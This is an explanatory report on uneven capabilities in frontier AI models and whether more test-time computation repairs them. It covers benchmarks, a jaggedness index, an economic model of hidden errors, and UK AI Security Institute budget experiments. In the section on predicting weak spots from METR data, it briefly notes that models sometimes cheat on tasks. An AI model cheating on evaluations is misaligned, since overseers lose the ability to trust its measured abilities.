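# Using test-time computation to repair uneven capabilities in frontier AI models, and what it costs

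## What uneven capabilities and test-time computation are

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have uneven capabilities. They match or beat human experts at some tasks but fail at others that people find no harder, or even trivially easy. Test-time computation is the computation a model uses after training, while producing an answer. Users can increase it, for instance by letting the model reason for longer or by running it several times on the same question. One proposed remedy for uneven capabilities is to use more test-time computation on tasks where a model is weak.

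OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a model from 2026, shows how uneven capabilities can be. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it set a record for mathematics on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale on which the research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks). In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave the same model 522 questions about ordinary pictures and video clips, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars or why a person stops running after a bus. The model got 53.6% right at its highest reasoning setting, while twenty people working under the same conditions got 93.1%. The selection of questions raises the human score a little, because reviewers kept a question only when they agreed unanimously on the answer, and about 85% of the drafts were discarded during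 the process. Even so, users would least expect a model that is strong at mathematics to miss questions whose answers everyone agrees on.

Failures on easy questions have become rarer in the newest models but have not disappeared. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that Google released in late November, begins with AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics and a formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. It then presents a picture of coffee mugs with the question of how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and models from several companies got it wrong. The five best models answer 96% to 98% of the exam's elementary questions correctly on a single attempt. Their 2% to 4% error rate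 probably overstates how often they fail on easy questions in general, because each group of questions was developed from one that at least one of five models from earlier in the year had answered incorrectly.

*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) goes further and finds that the gaps in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations" but about things like taste and judgment. However, Mollick had given the model long projects, including a business plan and a course website, which would not reveal simple errors such as miscounting mugs.

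### Where the vocabulary comes from

Decades before these models, the roboticist Hans Moravec had already observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could match adults at checkers or intelligence tests far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. Under this idea, now called Moravec's paradox, perception and movement are among the skills that are hard for computers. The visual failures above fit it well, as do 73% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues collected. The rest came from other kinds of tasks, and their exam includes simple text tasks such as following a strict formatting instruction.

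Newer terms don't make this division. Dell'Acqua and colleagues described a "jagged technological frontier" in a 2023 paper on an experiment with management consultants. The limits of what a model can do are irregular, so it may manage one task and fail at another that looks equally hard. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, coined "jagged intelligence" in 2024, and *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, 2026) brought the phrase to newspaper readers. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses "jagged" for models that reach expert level on many challenging tasks but fail at others that most people find simple, and it proposes metrics to measure this unevenness. All of these terms, and "spiky", mean uneven in the sense above.

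Terms like "jagged" describe uneven capabilities but don't explain them. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) points out that an explanation depends on knowing which intermediate quantities a task requires and whether the system computes and keeps them, and that researchers rarely know either about a large system.

### Tokens, attempts, set-ups and verifiers

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are usually a word or a piece of one. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, for example, Bhatia (2026) trained a small model on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. Bhatia wrote every game using a vocabulary of 17 tokens. The first 16 tokens of each game describe the starting board, and each later token names the next tile to move. At each step, the model assigns a probability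 to every token that could come next, and the program running the model picks one and adds it to the sequence. The model then uses the longer sequence for the next step. Large commercial models work the same way with far bigger vocabularies. Their programs usually pick tokens with some randomness, which is why the same question can get different answers.

Providers bill by the token. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. Reasoning tokens are billed as written tokens. On Guo and colleagues' everyday pictures and clips, GPT-6 Astra wrote an average of 2,896 tokens of reasoning for an answer of 40. At $40 per million, that is about 12 cents a question, nearly all of it for reasoning that the user may never see. A budget is the limit on the tokens,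 money or time that a model may use on one task.

An attempt is one complete run of a model at a task. What happens in it depends on the set-up: the program, tools, prompts and rules around the model, which engineers also call a harness or a scaffold. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% on a reasoning test, at a cost of about $26,000, with a standard set-up that lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The score belongs to the model and the set-up together. The difference can be large: Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, asked models to trace ropes and count regions in realistic images, and the best of them, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6% from the image alone. Coding agents that could write and run their own image-analysis programs solved between 24.7% and 50.6%. (Three people averaged 96.1%.)

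A verifier is anything that accepts, rejects or ranks answers, such as a suite of tests, a proof checker, a vote among attempts, another model or a person. It can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) illustrates both errors with GPT-4, by now an old model, on Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about stacking blocks. GPT-4's first plans were valid for 40 of 100 problems. When GPT-4 also judges the plans, its false acceptance rate is the share of wrong plans it passes, and its false rejection rate is the share of good plans it turns down. A false rejection wastes money on another attempt, while a false acceptance ends the task with a wrong answer, which is why an imperfect verifier limits the success rate that more attempts can reach.

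### Ways to spend more

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, groups sampling, checking, deliberation, verifiers and search under test-time computation. These methods give someone with a budget five options, which real set-ups often combine.

The simplest way to use more test-time computation is to let the model reason for longer. It writes out intermediate steps before the answer, and because each token is fed back in as input, later steps can use or correct earlier ones. Providers offer a "reasoning effort" setting with levels such as "high" or "max". Models differ a lot in how much they reason at such levels. In tests by Guo and colleagues, the average ranged from about 1,500 reasoning tokens per question for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to more than 10,000 for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

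A user can also run several separate attempts in parallel, rather than one long serial attempt that builds on itself. A bad start in one attempt doesn't affect the others, but no attempt can build on another's results, and a person or program must choose among the answers at the end. When answers are short, the program can return the most common one, which researchers call self-consistency.

Revision means giving a finished answer back to the model and asking it to improve it. Mollick asked Claude Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, the second was a children's game with bells to ring, and it took more feedback to get a good one. Each fix took the model minutes, but Mollick had to point out every problem, so revision requires a critic's effort as well as computation.

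In search, the model proposes several possible next steps, an evaluator scores the resulting partial solutions, and the program extends the promising ones and drops the rest. This avoids using computation to finish attempts that went wrong early, but it requires an evaluator that can judge partial solutions, and for many tasks no such evaluator exists.

In checking with retries, a verifier examines each whole answer. If it rejects the answer, the model tries again, with or without a report of what went wrong, until the verifier accepts an answer or the budget runs out. This suits programming well because a coding agent can run tests. The Auden course used a looser form of checking, in which Fable 5.2 had other agents criticize every word and compare the claims with the sources.

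Until 2024, most of this took deliberate work. Users wrote prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and researchers built the sampling and voting themselves. Then, on 12 September 2024 by Epoch AI's dating, OpenAI released o1-preview. It was an early reasoning model, meaning that its developer had trained it, by rewarding correct results, to reason at length before answering. It scored 135 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, against 129 for the previous month's version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, though the margins of error overlap. Epoch AI also found that the best score on the index began to rise almost twice as fast in 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. However, Epoch AI estimates that the change came in April, five months before o1-preview, and laboratories were putting more into reward-based training over the same period, so the faster rise can't be used to measure how much test-time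 computation contributed. In 2026, all 25 models that Guo and colleagues tested ran at a named level of reasoning effort.

### The proposal as a claim that could be false

Repairing weak skills this way works only if extra computation at test time makes them dependable at an acceptable price. It could fail in three ways. The extra computation might not improve the model's weak scores at all. It might improve them only enough for the model to succeed sometimes, which is little use to anyone who needs the task done every time. Or it might make the model dependable but cost more than using a stronger model or a person.

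The hope is that many failures are slips that another try would avoid. If a model gets a question right in 60% of attempts and the attempts are independent, there is a 99% chance that at least one of five will be right, and a good verifier could pick it out. Researchers call this probability coverage. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks in unfamiliar codebases, tested seven models five times on each task. Of the 699 model-task pairs, 26 earned full credit on every run and 14 earned nothing on every run. The other 659 fell in between, which seems to leave a lot of room for retries to help. But the benchmark gives partial credit, so a model that earns half marks on all five runs also falls in this middle group. On the hardest task, all seven models scored between 2.3% and 2.7%, which is above zero but looks very little like the result of slips.

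Some failures may repeat however often the model tries. *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), by Elorian, a company that helped to build the benchmark of everyday visual questions, shows six examples. One question shows a striped flag and asks which way the wind is blowing. The correct answer is toward the camera, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered on all three attempts that it blows from right to left across the frame. On each of the other five questions, all three models also gave the same wrong answer every time, so a vote would not have corrected any of the six failures. Elorian picked these examples for display, so they show that such failures exist but not how common they are. The wider results are consistent with the examples. On tasks that at least five models failed, Guo and colleagues found that a median of 80% of the failing models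 failed for the same reason.

Bhatia's puzzle model shows how a failure can persist across repeated attempts. It solves 99.9% of randomly scrambled boards but fails on a board that is one move from the solution. Random scrambling almost never produces a board that easy, so training had not prepared the model for one. The model gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%. If a program drew moves at random according to such probabilities, ten attempts would have less than a 27% chance of including even one that avoided the first mistake, let alone one that solved the puzzle. However, the model is tiny and does not reason before it moves, so longer reasoning was not available as a remedy.

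In frontier models, the outcome of reasoning depends on the information available to it. Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 failed first attempts by cause. Misreading something visible accounted for 53%, a wrong inference about something not shown for 41%, and faulty logic for only 5%. Zhang and colleagues suggest a possible mechanism. Current models appear to encode an image once, as a fixed sequence of tokens, although they may shift their attention among those tokens as they reason. If the sequence lacks the decisive detail, or the model never goes back to it, more reasoning will start from the same misreading of the image.

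## Measuring how uneven a model is

Before using more computation to improve a weak skill, a user has to establish how weak it is and relative to what. Raw test scores aren't enough for this, because a score of 60% on a hard test can be better than nearly everyone's, while 90% on an easy test may not be. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore propose comparing a model with people who take the same tests, which produces a profile with one standardized score for each skill. Under their definition, a model counts as smooth if it is strong where people are strong and weak where people are weak, however good or bad it is overall.

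### Choosing the skills and the people

A profile can list cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning, which psychologists already group into ten to twenty categories. A list that short is easy to read, but a buyer may not know whether a weakness in attention, for example, matters for the job. A profile can instead list practical skills such as coding or writing, which are easier to interpret but far more numerous. The US occupational database O\*NET lists 232 work activities, and its European counterpart ESCO lists about 14,000 skills, so any shortlist is somewhat arbitrary. Morris and colleagues also consider building profiles from the tasks people give to models. These profiles might suit policymakers, but they would change whenever usage did.

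In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) define 18 capabilities, including working memory and theory of mind (inferring what other people think). They use a language model to rate how much of each capability a benchmark question demands, from 0 to 5. They then use an AI system's answers to estimate the level of demand at which it starts to fail. They compare this to the high jump, where knowing that an athlete can clear two meters is more useful than knowing that the athlete cleared 85% of past attempts at unknown heights. Separately, 410 employees in six occupational fields rated how important the same capabilities are for their work. Combining the capability estimates with these ratings gives a relative score, which can be used to pick tasks worth piloting but can't establish that a system is good enough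 for any of them.

Prunty and colleagues profiled six AI systems and found more variation across capabilities than across model families. This suggests that a weakness in one company's model will often appear in a competitor's too.

The choice of people to compare a model with matters as much as the choice of skills. Comparing it with average adults shows where it would surprise an ordinary user, while comparing it with experts is more relevant to professional work. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recommends a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, with the same instructions and tools as the AI system. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) adds that the time limits should match too, and that researchers should document whom they excluded.

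Few benchmarks come close to this, because human testing is slow. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has 14,381 new or adapted questions about abilities such as knowing the limits of one's own knowledge. Only 153 of them could be tested on people, and those took each participant up to five hours. The 36 participants were engineers, PhD students and high-school students.

### The jaggedness index

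Once there are human results, Morris and colleagues convert the model's score on each task *i* into human standard deviations:

z′ᵢ = max(−C, min(C, (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ))

Here xᵢ is the model's score, μᵢ is the average human score and σᵢ is the human standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores vary. The fraction gives the model's distance from the average person in standard deviations. The rest of the formula clips this distance at a limit C, for example 3, so that one extraordinary skill can't dominate the profile.

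The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of these clipped scores across all N tasks, where z̄′ is their mean:

J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (z′ᵢ − z̄′)² ]

J is 0 if the model is ahead of people by the same amount on every task, or behind them by the same amount on every task. It reaches its maximum, C, if the model is at the upper limit on half the tasks and at the lower limit on the other half.

Morris and colleagues work through an example with two Google models from 2025 and two tests. The mathematics test is the AIME, a 15-question contest for strong high-school students. The visual test is ARC-AGI-1, in which the solver infers a rule from a few example grids of colored squares.

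| Model | Test | Human average | Human standard deviation | Model's score | Standardized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 75% | 0.47 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's score in mathematics is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99. If human scores follow a normal distribution, this puts the model in roughly the top 3% of contestants, while its −1.02 in visual reasoning puts it in the bottom 16% of people. The two scores have a mean of 0.49, and each is about 1.50 from it, which gives J = 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro has a mean of 1.38 and a J of 0.91. It scores higher on both tests, and it is less uneven because it improved much more on the test where Gemini 2.5 Pro was weak.

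Two tasks are enough to illustrate the method but not to measure how uneven a model is. With only two scores, J is half the distance between them. The fall in J from 1.50 to 0.91 reflects a 34-point gain on one set of puzzles, and a user can learn nothing from it about coding, memory or the mugs and flags of the previous section. If the second test had been another mathematics contest, both models might have looked almost perfectly smooth.

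The example also compares the models with two different groups of people. Morris and colleagues treat the AIME contestants as experts, while the ARC-AGI-1 figures describe people in general. If typical adults took the AIME, most would probably score close to zero, and both models would reach the upper limit of 3. J would then be 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.26 for Gemini 3 Pro, although neither model had changed.

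A model with full marks on both tests would have standardized scores of 2.50 in mathematics and 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1, because the average person is already closer to the top of the scale on ARC-AGI-1. Its J would be 0.47, so even a model that made no mistakes would count as somewhat uneven. Gemini 2.5 Pro's J would fall to zero if its standardized mathematics score dropped to the level of its ARC-AGI-1 score. J is therefore informative only alongside the average score, and finding a weak spot requires the profile of individual test scores.

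### Tasks at the edge of the human range

The index works worst on tasks that almost everyone gets right, where a model's failures seem strangest. Suppose people average 99% on such a test, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. A model that scores 96% is three standard deviations below that average. With C at 3, its clipped score is −3, the same as that of a model that scores zero, even though the first model might need only an occasional retry and the second might be useless.

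If everyone gets everything right, the standard deviation is zero and the formula is undefined. Li and colleagues found in a pilot that scores on two of their 15 functions were stuck at 100%. A similar problem arises when no human can do a task, because there is no human spread by which to divide the model's score.

Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to the 99th or 99.9th percentile of human performance, which would put C at 2.3 or 3.1. They also mention replacing the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of people's scores from the middle score. That makes the measure less sensitive to outliers, but the median absolute deviation can also be zero, which happens when more than half the people have the same score.

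Burnell and colleagues avoid the division by reporting the percentage of people whom a system outperforms. This figure is always between 0 and 100, so it needs no clipping. But if everyone in the sample has a perfect score, a system that misses one question outperforms nobody, just like a system that misses all of them. For easy tasks, then, the plain failure rate is the most useful figure, and the human comparison only establishes that the task is easy.

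### Profiles of recent models

Morris and colleagues calculated real values for just two tasks, and Burnell and colleagues show profiles only of hypothetical systems. Other researchers have measured fuller profiles, though with different skills and baselines.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested models on ten equally weighted cognitive domains, with a well-educated adult as the standard. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both models were strong on tasks that drew on knowledge and very weak at storing long-term memories, a difference the overall scores don't show.

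Li and colleagues, who also tested models from 2025, found an even clearer case of an average hiding differences. On the questions that people also answered, the best model's overall score was 66.8, almost identical to the engineers' 66.7. Yet the top model scores were higher than those of all three human groups on nine of the 13 functions that could be compared. The median model score was 57.9 overall, and the median was higher than the human scores on only one function.

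A late-August statistical analysis of 2026 models combined published benchmark results into scores for four skills and placed nine levels of human expertise on the same scales. The leading models ranked above every human group in scientific knowledge, but on abstract puzzles they were probably above average people and below experts. The science result is due in large part to breadth of recall, since even specialists do poorly on questions outside their subfield. The data covered only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark. Four of the analysis's ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the leading models ranked below the average person on the puzzles.

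None of these profiles shows how much a model's performance varies within a category. A model could score 80% in "strategy" because it plays every game fairly well, or because it plays most games perfectly and loses badly at a few that look no different from the rest. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) designed a measure to distinguish these two cases. They generated 50 new two-player betting games with hidden cards, so that no model could have memorized them, and had twelve models play more than 40,000 matches against each other. They also measured five properties of each game, such as its size and how much the best move depends on what happens later in the deal.

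For each model, a smooth function fitted to its results on 49 of the games predicts its strength on the remaining one, given the games' properties. The variation that the function fails to predict, minus the part due to chance, is the model's "local jaggedness", its tendency to do well at one game and badly at a similar one. The older open model Llama 3.3 70B had by far the highest value, 0.35 times the spread of payoffs when both players move at random. The frontier models that played in the spring had values between 0.08 and 0.12. In this narrow family of games, at least, a stronger model's results were a better guide to how it would do on a similar game. The values for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which were added in September, are less certain because each model faced only one opponent on most games. No humans played, so the experiment can't show whether the models did badly at games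 that people find easy.

Subtracting the noise reduced the variation specific to particular combinations of model and game from 62% to 34% of the variation in overall strength between models, so nearly half of the apparent unevenness was noise. The formula for J has no such correction. A model that truly succeeds at 60% of the tasks in a category will score between about 50% and 70% on a 25-task test two times out of three. Even a model that is equally good at every category will therefore look uneven across several short tests, and the lowest score may be due to bad luck. The cheapest safeguard is to test the suspected weak spot again on new tasks before paying to repair it.

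### Why average quality misleads users

Even a precise average can lead to a bad decision if users can't tell which of their tasks the model will get wrong. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) builds an economic model of this problem. It places all possible tasks along a line, with scattered points where the AI has the right answer. Between these points the AI has to interpolate, so its expected squared error is zero at each point and largest halfway between two neighboring points. Across a gap of length X, the expected squared error averages X/6.

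Gans explains the consequence with a bridge of alternating 2-meter and 8-meter spans. The average span is 5 meters, but someone crossing the bridge spends 20% of the walk on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average weighted by distance walked is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters. A person who considers spans of up to 6 meters safe would trust the bridge based on the first average but should refuse to cross based on the second. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. If a user's tasks are equally likely to fall anywhere on the line, they are likewise more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one.

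If the points lie at random, with an average of λ per unit of length, the average gap has length 1/λ. Longer gaps contain more tasks, so the gap around a task has an average length of 2/λ, and the user's expected error is 1/(3λ). A benchmark that took one question from each gap, regardless of length, would give an expected error of 1/(6λ), half the user's.

Whether a user should adopt the model then depends on whether they can see its gaps. Let q be the largest error at which an answer is still worth having, which is small when mistakes are serious or hard to check. A user who can't see the gaps has to accept or reject the model for all tasks at once. They should accept it only if 1/(3λ) is no more than q. A user who can see the gaps can rely on the model near the known points and do the other tasks some other way, so they gain something even from a model that the first user should reject.

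Gans also uses the model to explain why unevenness might persist as AI improves. Doubling the number of pylons in the bridge shortens the spans to 1 and 4 meters. The cautious walker can now cross, but 80% of the walk is still on the longer spans. In general, the user's expected error is (1 + CV²)/(6λ), where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean. For points placed at random, CV is 1 whatever λ is, so adding knowledge in the same irregular pattern raises λ but leaves CV unchanged. Directing new training data at the longest gaps lowers CV, and perfectly even spacing would halve the error with the same number of points.

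Unevenness persists in this theoretical model because of the assumption that developers add knowledge at random. Developers have good reasons not to, since they can look for failures and train on them. The model therefore shows only that unevenness can persist despite broad improvement.

The claim that users meet more errors than the average suggests is also conditional, because it requires tasks to arrive evenly along the line. People may mostly bring work that developers have trained models on most heavily, such as common programming tasks, and would then meet fewer errors than a broad benchmark predicts. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), a retitled version of the paper, gives the general rule that losses in deployment exceed losses on the benchmark exactly when an organization's most frequent tasks are the ones the system handles worst.

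Suppose a model fails at 2% of tasks in one category and 20% in another. Its failure rate on a benchmark with equal numbers of both would be 11%. A company with 80% of its work in the weak category would see failures on 16.4% of its tasks, while a company with the opposite mix would see 5.6%. Neither can work this out from the 11%, which is why Gans wants providers to report performance by task category, so that each organization can apply its own weights. This depends on the model performing fairly evenly within each category. If it fails at one kind of invoice and handles all others, a company that receives mainly that kind will see far more failures than a good score for "invoices" suggests.

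### Predicting the weak spots from the tasks

Evaluators could measure fewer categories if a few visible properties of a task predicted whether a model would struggle. One researcher looked for such properties in data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and found little evidence of them.

METR measures a model by its time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it. The researcher calculated how much better or worse GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 did on each task than expected from its length. GPT-5.4 then entered each task's environment and graded the task on about 25 properties, most of them yes-or-no questions. These included whether an agent could easily check its own score, whether the task resembled likely training material, and whether it required a new idea.

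The researcher had named three combinations of properties in advance as the most promising. All had small effects with wide margins of error, and one effect was in the opposite direction from the one expected. Among the other properties, only one had a significant effect in the expected direction. Models did somewhat better when known approaches were enough to solve the task, but this result was barely significant, and on only one of three statistical measures.

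The researcher still believes the models are uneven and mainly blames the data and the method. All the tasks are software tasks that a computer can grade, so they may leave out the largest contrasts. GPT-5.4 may have graded some properties wrongly, and a yes-or-no answer is often too crude. The estimates of how long experts need are also imperfect, and a model that cheats on a task gets zero even if it could have solved it honestly. The researcher's best guess is still that models do better on tasks close to their training and on tasks where they can raise a score step by step.

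The null result has so many limitations that it is only weak evidence against that guess. It is a stronger reason not to rely on a checklist of task properties to decide where a model needs help. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* instead studies small networks trained on an artificial task whose two layers of calculation are known exactly. This makes the causes of failure easier to trace, but frontier models may fail for different reasons.

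### Recording the budget

A profile should also include the computation budget behind each score. According to Costa, a benchmark result depends on the model, the benchmark version, the prompts or agent program, the test-time computation allowed, the judge and the date. Morris and colleagues' worked example gives a single score per test and no budget. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 41% on visual puzzles could therefore reflect a lasting weakness or a low computation limit, and J doesn't distinguish between the two. Costa also warns that scores at one fixed budget can understate what systems can do or rank them in the wrong order.

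Tools raise the same difficulty. Morris and colleagues compare a model without tools to people without tools, and they note that results for a whole system could differ. The rope-tracing tests in the previous section are an example. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools. This is more useful for a buyer, who will use the whole system, but it means that changing the set-up can change the profile even when the model stays the same.

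To help someone decide whether to use more computation in a category where a model is weak, a record should give the model's success rate in that category, the number of tasks and attempts behind it, the human result under similar conditions, and the set-up, reasoning effort and tokens used. It also needs results from the same tasks with at least two amounts of computation, because a single measurement can locate a weakness without showing whether more computation would reduce it.

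## Testing whether a larger budget raises the weak scores

Running the same tasks at two budgets shows whether a weak score changes. Plotting success against tokens over the full range shows more, and it needn't use more compute than the larger of the two tests, because the results for every smaller budget can be read from the same long attempts.

### Drawing the curve

To draw the curve, a tester sets a cap well above the usual budget, runs the model several times on each task, and records how many tokens each attempt had used when it first gave a correct answer. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, define the curve of a single attempt *i* as:

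Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

Here t is the token budget, sᵢ is the attempt's final score (1 if it solved the task, 0 if it didn't), and κᵢ is the number of tokens the attempt had used when it reached that score. The average of Sᵢ(t) over all attempts is the success rate at that budget.

In an invented example, a model makes five attempts at one task, each capped at 10 million tokens. Four attempts find the answer, after 0.4, 0.9, 3 and 7 million tokens, and the fifth fails. The success rate is 40% at 1 million tokens, 60% at 5 million and 80% at 10 million, so a tester who stopped at 1 million would have reported 40%. Testers usually plot tokens on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step multiplies the budget by the same factor.

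This shortcut assumes that the model works the same way under any token cap. A model told it has few tokens may answer sooner, so a curve drawn from long attempts can understate what the model would achieve on a small budget.

### Plateaus and runs cut short

If the curve is still rising at the cap, the final score is only a lower bound. McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope over the last doubling of the budget:

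g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

In this formula, y is the success rate in percentage points. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, g is the gain in points per tenfold increase in tokens. They treat a curve as flattening when g is below 1, meaning the last doubling of tokens added less than 0.3 points. In the invented case, the last doubling added 20 points, so g is 66 and the test clearly stopped too early.

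The rule is unreliable when there are few attempts. With 60 attempts, a single success in the second half of the budget adds 1.7 points and makes g 5.5. Seeing no late successes also proves little, because even if 5% of attempts would succeed late, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in 60.

A flat curve can also be misleading. The model may have reached the limit of its ability, or a limit on time or turns may have stopped it early. The tester therefore has to record why each attempt ended. Readers of published scores can rarely check why attempts ended. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 sources that reported results on the benchmarks in their study, and 42 gave no token limit.

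### The AI Security Institute's experiment

McFadyen and most of the co-authors work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They gave six models budgets far above the usual ones. The models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

The main experiment used five benchmarks. The model could write and run programs on three of them: TerminalBench (86 command-line tasks), a sample of SWE-Bench Pro (100 tasks from real software projects), and a set from FrontierMath (12 very difficult mathematics problems). It had no tools for the other two, which were 100 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam and 100 hard medical conversations from HealthBench. The researchers left out the multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam because a model with many tries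 could guess the answers.

Each model made ten attempts at every task. In five of them it got no feedback beyond confirmation that each answer had been saved, and it could then submit another, up to 999 times. In the other five it got perfect feedback, meaning it learned whether each submission was correct, and the attempt ended at the first correct one. On HealthBench, where answers earn partial credit, the model learned its number of points instead. In both conditions a prompt invited the model to refine its answer or try a substantially different approach.

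When the accumulated text of an attempt passed 130,000 tokens, a summary written by the model replaced the earlier part so that the attempt could continue. If another model judged three or more consecutive submissions equivalent, the attempt ended, even with most of its budget unspent.

McFadyen and colleagues also reused AISI's results on two cybersecurity benchmarks, both with perfect feedback. Ten models attempted the first, a set of 71 short hacking tasks. Five models attempted the second, The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network.

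### What the larger budgets added

The table gives the average gain across the six models, in percentage points except for HealthBench, which uses its own point scale.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Enlarged budget | Gain without feedback | Gain with perfect feedback | Gain overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 8.3 | 15.5 | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.4 | 11.9 | 11.7 |
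| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The two large gains don't reliably predict how much a particular model would improve, because they varied between models by almost as much as their average. FrontierMath also had only 12 problems, so each was worth more than 8 points, and the newer models may have been trained on some of these public problems.

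The rows are hard to compare because the budgets grew by different factors: 625 for HealthBench, 78 for Humanity's Last Exam, and only 1.4 for TerminalBench. Dividing each gain by the number of tenfold increases in budget gives 11.7 points per tenfold increase for FrontierMath, about 9 for TerminalBench, 6 for Humanity's Last Exam, 1 for SWE-Bench Pro, and 0.1 for HealthBench. TerminalBench gained 1.3 points, but its score was therefore still rising with budget. At the cap, all six models were above the threshold for g.

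This also explains why AISI has published a much larger figure for the same benchmark. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 post, reports a gain of about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. This is probably a relative increase, since the post's figure for mathematics and academic questions, about 22%, matches McFadyen and colleagues' results only if it is relative. With average scores of about 66% at the large budgets, a 25% relative increase would be about 13 points. The rest of the difference comes from the starting budget. Public TerminalBench evaluations limit time, not tokens, and McFadyen and colleagues estimate that these limits correspond to between 932,000 and 7.3 million tokens. The post's comparison starts near the bottom of that range, while the table's starts at the top. A user who now stops at 1 million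 tokens may therefore gain a lot from raising the budget to 10 million, while one who already allows 7 million would gain little.

How the attempts ended helps interpret the flat curves. Without feedback, every HealthBench attempt and 92% of SWE-Bench Pro attempts ended because the model kept repeating its answer. A larger budget would not have helped those attempts, though a different prompt or a fresh start might have. On TerminalBench, 34% of attempts without feedback ran out of tokens, so a larger budget is worth testing there.

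The clearest plateau is on HealthBench, where all six models' scores levelled off within 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that more computation helps little where feedback is weak or absent. McFadyen and colleagues don't rule out other explanations: the models may lack the medical knowledge, the automatic grader may fail to recognize better answers, or the set-up may not suit the task.

The score at which a model plateaus matters too. On The Last Ones, the oldest and newest of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, both stopped improving before the cap of 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5 had probably reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

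### Long tasks need larger budgets

A category may score poorly simply because its tasks are long. For 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, AISI compared the time a skilled person needs with the fewest tokens any tested agent used to solve the task. The number of tokens grows roughly as a power of the human time, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens.

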